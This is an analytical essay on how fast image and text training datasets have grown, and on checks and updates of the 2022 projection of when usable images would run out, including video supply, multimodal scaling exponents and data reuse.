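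Some published totals count the same examples more than once. Siméoni and colleagues mention more than 40 billion pairs for Google's SigLIP 2 and 86 billion samples for Meta's Perception Encoder, but these figures probably count each example again on every training pass. CLIP made 32 passes through its 400 million pairs, which would count as 12.8 billion by the same method.

### Which grew faster, images or text?

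The largest image datasets grew much faster than the average rate of 0.09 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year for vision. From 1.28 million images in 2012 to 100 billion pairs in 2025, the rate is:

log₁₀(100 billion / 1.28 million) / 13 = 4.89 / 13 ≈ 0.38 OOM per year

That is a factor of 2.4 per year, or a doubling every ten months. The table compares this rate with those from other starting points. Each rate is a rough calculation from two end points, not a published estimate. The text figures come from Epoch AI's records, and all end with Alibaba's Qwen3, at 36 trillion words in April 2025. The image figures all end with WebLI-100B.

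| Starting point | Size | OOM per year | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: full ImageNet, 2011 | 14.2 million | 0.27 | 1.9 |
| Images: standard ImageNet, 2012 | 1.28 million | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Images: Instagram, 2018 | 3.5 billion | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| Text: RNN LM, September 2010 | 6.4 million | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| Text: NLP from scratch, November 2011 | 850 million | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| Text: Word2Vec, October 2013 | 33 billion | 0.26 | 1.8 |

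Text datasets grew faster from 2010 than image datasets did from 2012, but more slowly if the text measurement starts in 2013. NLP from scratch had the largest text set in the records up to the end of 2012, and starting there gives a growth rate of 0.34, barely different from 0.38. Text growth looks fast from 2010 because the record size rose about 5,000-fold in the next three years. Image growth looks fast from 2012 because the standard ImageNet set was much smaller than the largest image set available.

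The growth rates for text also depend on the choice of end point. Epoch AI's largest text entry is 150 trillion words, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this may be an error, because a smaller model released the same day is listed at only 23 trillion. Using the larger figure would raise the text rate to 0.50 when measured from 2010 and 0.31 when measured from 2013.

For images, the more important choice is whether to measure raw or curated data. Google built WebLI-100B for an experiment and barely filtered it, while developers usually filter text heavily before training a language model. If the trend ends with the 1.69 billion images that Meta selected for DINOv3 instead of WebLI-100B, the growth rate since 2012 is 0.24 orders of magnitude per year, slightly below the rate for text since 2013.

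## The 2022 projection of when images would run out

In October 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many images existed and projected how many the largest models would use in future years. They expected the two numbers to meet between about 2030 and 2060.

### Stock, demand and dates

The team estimated the stock by counting the photos on social media and adding one image for every second of usable YouTube video. They combined this count with an outside estimate and got a median of 4.36 trillion images, growing by about 8% a year.

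Two projections of demand started from a dataset of 3 billion images, the size of JFT-3B. The historical projection continued the past trend for vision datasets, a doubling every 41.5 months. The compute projection assumed that data would grow with the square root of compute, so a developer with 100 times the compute would use ten times as many images. This rule comes from language models, where the best use of extra compute is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion. Since compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, each grows as the square root of compute.

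Image datasets would reach the stock of available images in 2046 (90% interval 2037 to 2063) under the historical projection and in 2039 (2032 to 2050) under the compute projection. For high-quality text, the kind developers usually train on, both projections gave 2024. For low-quality text, the historical projection gave 2032 and the compute projection 2040. The compute projection gave an earlier date for images and a later one for low-quality text because image datasets had been growing slowly and text datasets quickly.

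In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary from the following month, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) attached strong caveats to these dates. All the dates assume that trends in data use and production will continue and that nobody will find a much more efficient way to learn from data, assumptions the team called unrealistic. The team had also spent less time on the stock of images than on text, and thought its image figures were best read as lower bounds. These caveats help explain why it put the chance of a significant slowdown by 2040 at only 20%, even though one of its median dates for images was 2039.

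### Checking the sums

The published lower bound for the stock is 8.11 trillion images, almost twice the median. This is most likely an error in the exponent, and the intended figure was probably 811 billion.

The 2046 date has a bigger problem, because it does not follow from the published inputs. If a dataset of D images grows by g orders of magnitude (OOM) per year and a stock of S images grows by s, they meet after

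t = log₁₀(S / D) / (g − s) years

The stock was about 1,450 times as large as the dataset, which makes the numerator 3.16. A doubling every 41.5 months gives g = 0.087, and growth of 8% a year gives s = 0.033. The dataset would therefore catch up with the stock after 59 years, in the early 2080s. Even if the stock had stopped growing in 2022, the dataset would not match it until about 2059.

Changing the growth rate or the stock to another value within the published ranges still gives a date after 2046. Even if the stock doesn't grow, datasets would reach it in about 2050 at 31% a year, the fastest growth that Villalobos and colleagues thought likely. Using the corrected lower bound of 811 billion images and the past trend, also with a fixed stock, gives about 2051. Datasets would have to grow by about 48% a year to reach the median stock in 2046. The team does not explain the difference.

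The 2039 date is more plausible. It requires datasets to grow by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Under the square-root rule, compute would then grow by 0.46 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.9. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) puts recent compute growth at a factor of four a year, so the 2039 date allows for some slowdown.

### How the projection compares with 2025

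At the historical rate, the largest dataset would have grown from 3 billion images in 2022 to 5.5 billion in 2025. It would have reached about 15 billion at the average rate that gave the 2039 date, and 24 billion if compute had quadrupled each year. Google's WebLI-100B, with 100 billion image-text pairs, was 18 times the size of the historical projection and four times the size of the highest one.

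Part of the projection's error came from its starting point of 3 billion images. By 2022, LAION-5B, BASIC's training set and the original WebLI were all larger than that. But even a projection that started from WebLI's 10 billion images would have reached only 18 billion by 2025 at the historical growth rate.

The historical projection looks better when compared with curated datasets, because DINOv3 was trained on 1.7 billion images, fewer than the projection's starting point. But the 17 billion images Meta selected them from matter more for estimating when images will run out.

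If the stock has grown by 8% a year since 2022, it reached about 5.5 trillion images in 2025, or 55 times the size of WebLI-100B. The table applies the formula above to this smaller margin, using different growth rates for the largest dataset.

| Growth rate, starting from 100 billion in 2025 | OOM per year | Year the dataset reaches the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend for all notable vision models | 0.087 | 2057 |
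| Largest image datasets, 2018 to 2025 | 0.21 | 2035 |
| Average rate behind the 2039 date | 0.23 | 2034 |
| Largest image datasets, 2012 to 2025 | 0.38 | 2030 |

The early dates are possible only if someone keeps collecting images at that pace. The results from WebLI-100B give little reason to do so, because its extra image-text pairs helped mainly with rare subjects and languages.

However, no developer can use the whole stock. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues argued that private text on social media was unlikely to be very useful for training, because using it would gravely violate users' privacy and it is split among competing companies. The same objections apply to an image stock built largely from social media photos. Many of these images also lack a useful caption. LAION found about 50 billion candidate image-text pairs in the Common Crawl web archive, about 1% of 4.36 trillion. A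 developer who needs text with each image could therefore run short well before one who trains on images alone, as Meta did with DINOv3.

In 2024 Epoch AI moved its projected date for running out of high-quality text from 2024 to 2028, mainly because it had underestimated the stock. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections such as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They had also found that models could train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, concludes that training data, compute, investment and energy can feasibly keep growing until 2030.

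### Does video make the supply nearly unlimited?

In the comments on *Trends in training dataset sizes*, the 2022 study of past growth, one reader called the supply of vision data "nearly unbounded", unlike the finite supply of good human text. Another cited a rough calculation by a commenter called IL, who had argued that even video was limited, assuming that only 1% of it was useful. The second reader thought 1% was far too low, but added that raising it to 100% would hardly change the conclusion.

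A hundredfold larger stock of images would postpone the date when images run out by about six years if datasets grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude per year, the rate for the largest image datasets since 2012, and by 37 years if they grew at the historical rate for all vision models.

In their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues considered only whether images and video could relieve a shortage of text, and gave no new date for when images would run out. Epoch AI says the revision focused on text because the most capable models are trained mainly on text, and because images and video are easier to produce.

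To compare images with text, the researchers counted each image as about 30 text tokens. This is a middle value between an earlier estimate that an image contains three or more tokens of information and the hundreds of tokens that image models often use. People take perhaps a couple of trillion photos a year, so ten years of photos come to a few hundred trillion tokens. The table in the revision lists 300 trillion, which corresponds to 10 trillion images. This is more than twice the 2022 median, but it includes photos that people never put online.

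For video, they started from the 500 hours that people upload to YouTube every minute, or about 1 trillion seconds a year. They treated each second as one image, assumed ten years of uploads at this rate, and divided by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to estimate all the video on the web, which gives about 135 trillion seconds. At 30 tokens per second, that is around 4,000 trillion tokens, but the revision lists 1,350 trillion, which fits 10 tokens per second.

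The difference affects the comparison with text. The researchers estimated that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, holds 510 trillion tokens of text. At the stated 30 tokens per second, video would supply eight times as many tokens as this text, not under three times as many. Their view that visual data would not change the outlook for long still holds, because they expected text datasets to grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude per year, and at that rate adding the video would postpone a shortage by only about two and a half years.

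Later in 2024, Epoch AI estimated a much smaller stock of video, 10 trillion seconds, along with about 10 trillion images. The video figure is close to ten years of uploads to YouTube alone. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, the total is about 440 trillion tokens, which would roughly double the supply of training data. If each second of video counts as one image, the total is 20 trillion images, nearly five times the 2022 median. Epoch AI's high estimate is 40 trillion.

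These figures cover only existing video. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the 7 billion image sensors manufactured in 2020 could record 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video in a year, about 1,000 times the amount on the web. But a camera that films the same street all day produces 86,400 seconds of nearly identical pictures, so the number of seconds is a poor measure of how much a model could learn from the video. The researchers also suggest that most of the useful information in a video might be in the speech, which amounts to at most four or five tokens per second.

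Experiments suggest that raw video can supplement a collection of captioned images but not replace it. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and other data, including video sampled at one frame per second. Adding video without captions did not make the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, and may have helped slightly. Image-text pairs were still essential for learning to answer questions about pictures and to generate them.

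### How much visual data extra compute calls for

The compute projection borrowed its square-root rule from language models, and in 2026 three research groups tested how well such a rule describes visual data. Each group expressed its results as

D ∝ C^b

where D is the best amount of data, C is compute and b is the exponent. The square-root rule corresponds to b = 0.5.

All three groups tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, whereas dense models use all of them. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found that text and visual data should grow at the same rate, while Tong and colleagues found that visual data should grow faster. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, got much lower exponents for both.

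Tong et al. and Wu et al. used similar methods. For a fixed amount of compute, they compared models of different sizes, with smaller models seeing more data, and found the size that gave the lowest error. They repeated this at other levels of compute. Khandelwal et al. instead fitted one formula for the error to their training runs and used it to calculate the best balance of model size and data. The last two columns of the table below show how many times more data a developer would need with 100 times the compute.

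| Study and type of model | b, visual data | b, text | Visual data | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | 0.63 | 0.53 | 18× | 11× |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | 0.64 | 0.59 | 19× | 15× |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10× | 10× |
| Wu and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | 0.31 to 0.38 | 0.35 | 4× to 6× | 5× |

The type of model doesn't explain the disagreement. Tong and colleagues got nearly the same visual exponent for both types, and Khandelwal and colleagues cite an earlier result of 0.47 for dense models.

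A more likely reason is that the models were learning different things. Tong and colleagues trained theirs to generate images by removing noise from a compressed representation, and measured the error on that task. Khandelwal and colleagues turned each image into a sequence of tokens and trained the model to predict the next one, as a language model does. Their measure of visual error also included the captions. Wu and colleagues fed in image patches directly and used the training error because they lacked a good separate test for combined image and text data.

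Wu and colleagues' low exponent for images is weak evidence that images in particular need less data, because their exponent for text was also well below the usual value of about 0.5. Something in their set-up may have lowered both. Comparing images with text within each study is more informative, and suggests that the best amount of visual data grows about as fast as the best amount of text, or somewhat faster.

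Tong and colleagues describe a larger gap, with the ratio of visual data to text data in their dense models having to be 51 times as high at a trillion parameters as at a billion. This figure assumes equal model size, and at a given size, training on the ideal amount of visual data takes more compute than training on the ideal amount of text. At equal compute, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the ratio only 1.6-fold.

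In most cases, these exponents move the 2022 compute projection by years rather than decades. If compute grows at the rate implied by the 2039 date and everything else stays the same, an exponent of 0.63 gives a date of about 2035, 0.38 gives 2045, and 0.31 gives about 2052. These dates depend on a long extrapolation. Khandelwal and colleagues fitted their law to runs of at most 150 billion tokens, and they warn that a different way of turning images into tokens could change the exponents. The studies also measure visual data in tokens or patches, so the results apply to a count of images only if the number of tokens per image stays fixed.

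### Reusing the same images

Developers can also stretch a limited stock by making more passes through it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), researchers found that up to four passes through the same text worked almost as well as the same amount of new text. Khandelwal and colleagues found that images lose their value much sooner. They fitted the total value of r passes, measured in passes through fresh data, as

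value = 1 + R(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R))

with R = 1.00 for visual data. The second pass is then worth 63% of a pass through new images, the third 23% and the fifth only 3%. However many passes a model makes, their total value never exceeds that of two passes through fresh data.

The limit may be partly due to the type of model. Khandelwal and colleagues tested only mixture-of-experts models, and they cite evidence that these overfit repeated text (learn the particular examples too closely) sooner than dense models do.

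Google's experiment with WebLI-100B seems to conflict with the formula. Ten passes through 10 billion pairs did almost as well on standard benchmarks as one pass through 100 billion, but under the formula they would be worth only about 20 billion fresh pairs. The two are compatible if 20 billion fresh pairs are already nearly as good as 100 billion for those benchmarks. The training tasks also differed. Google's models learned to match images with texts, and a model that has to reproduce an image's details may stop learning from a repeated example sooner.

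If the limit of two holds, repeating images at most doubles the effective stock. At the growth rate behind the 2039 date, a doubling would delay the point where images run out by about a year and a half.
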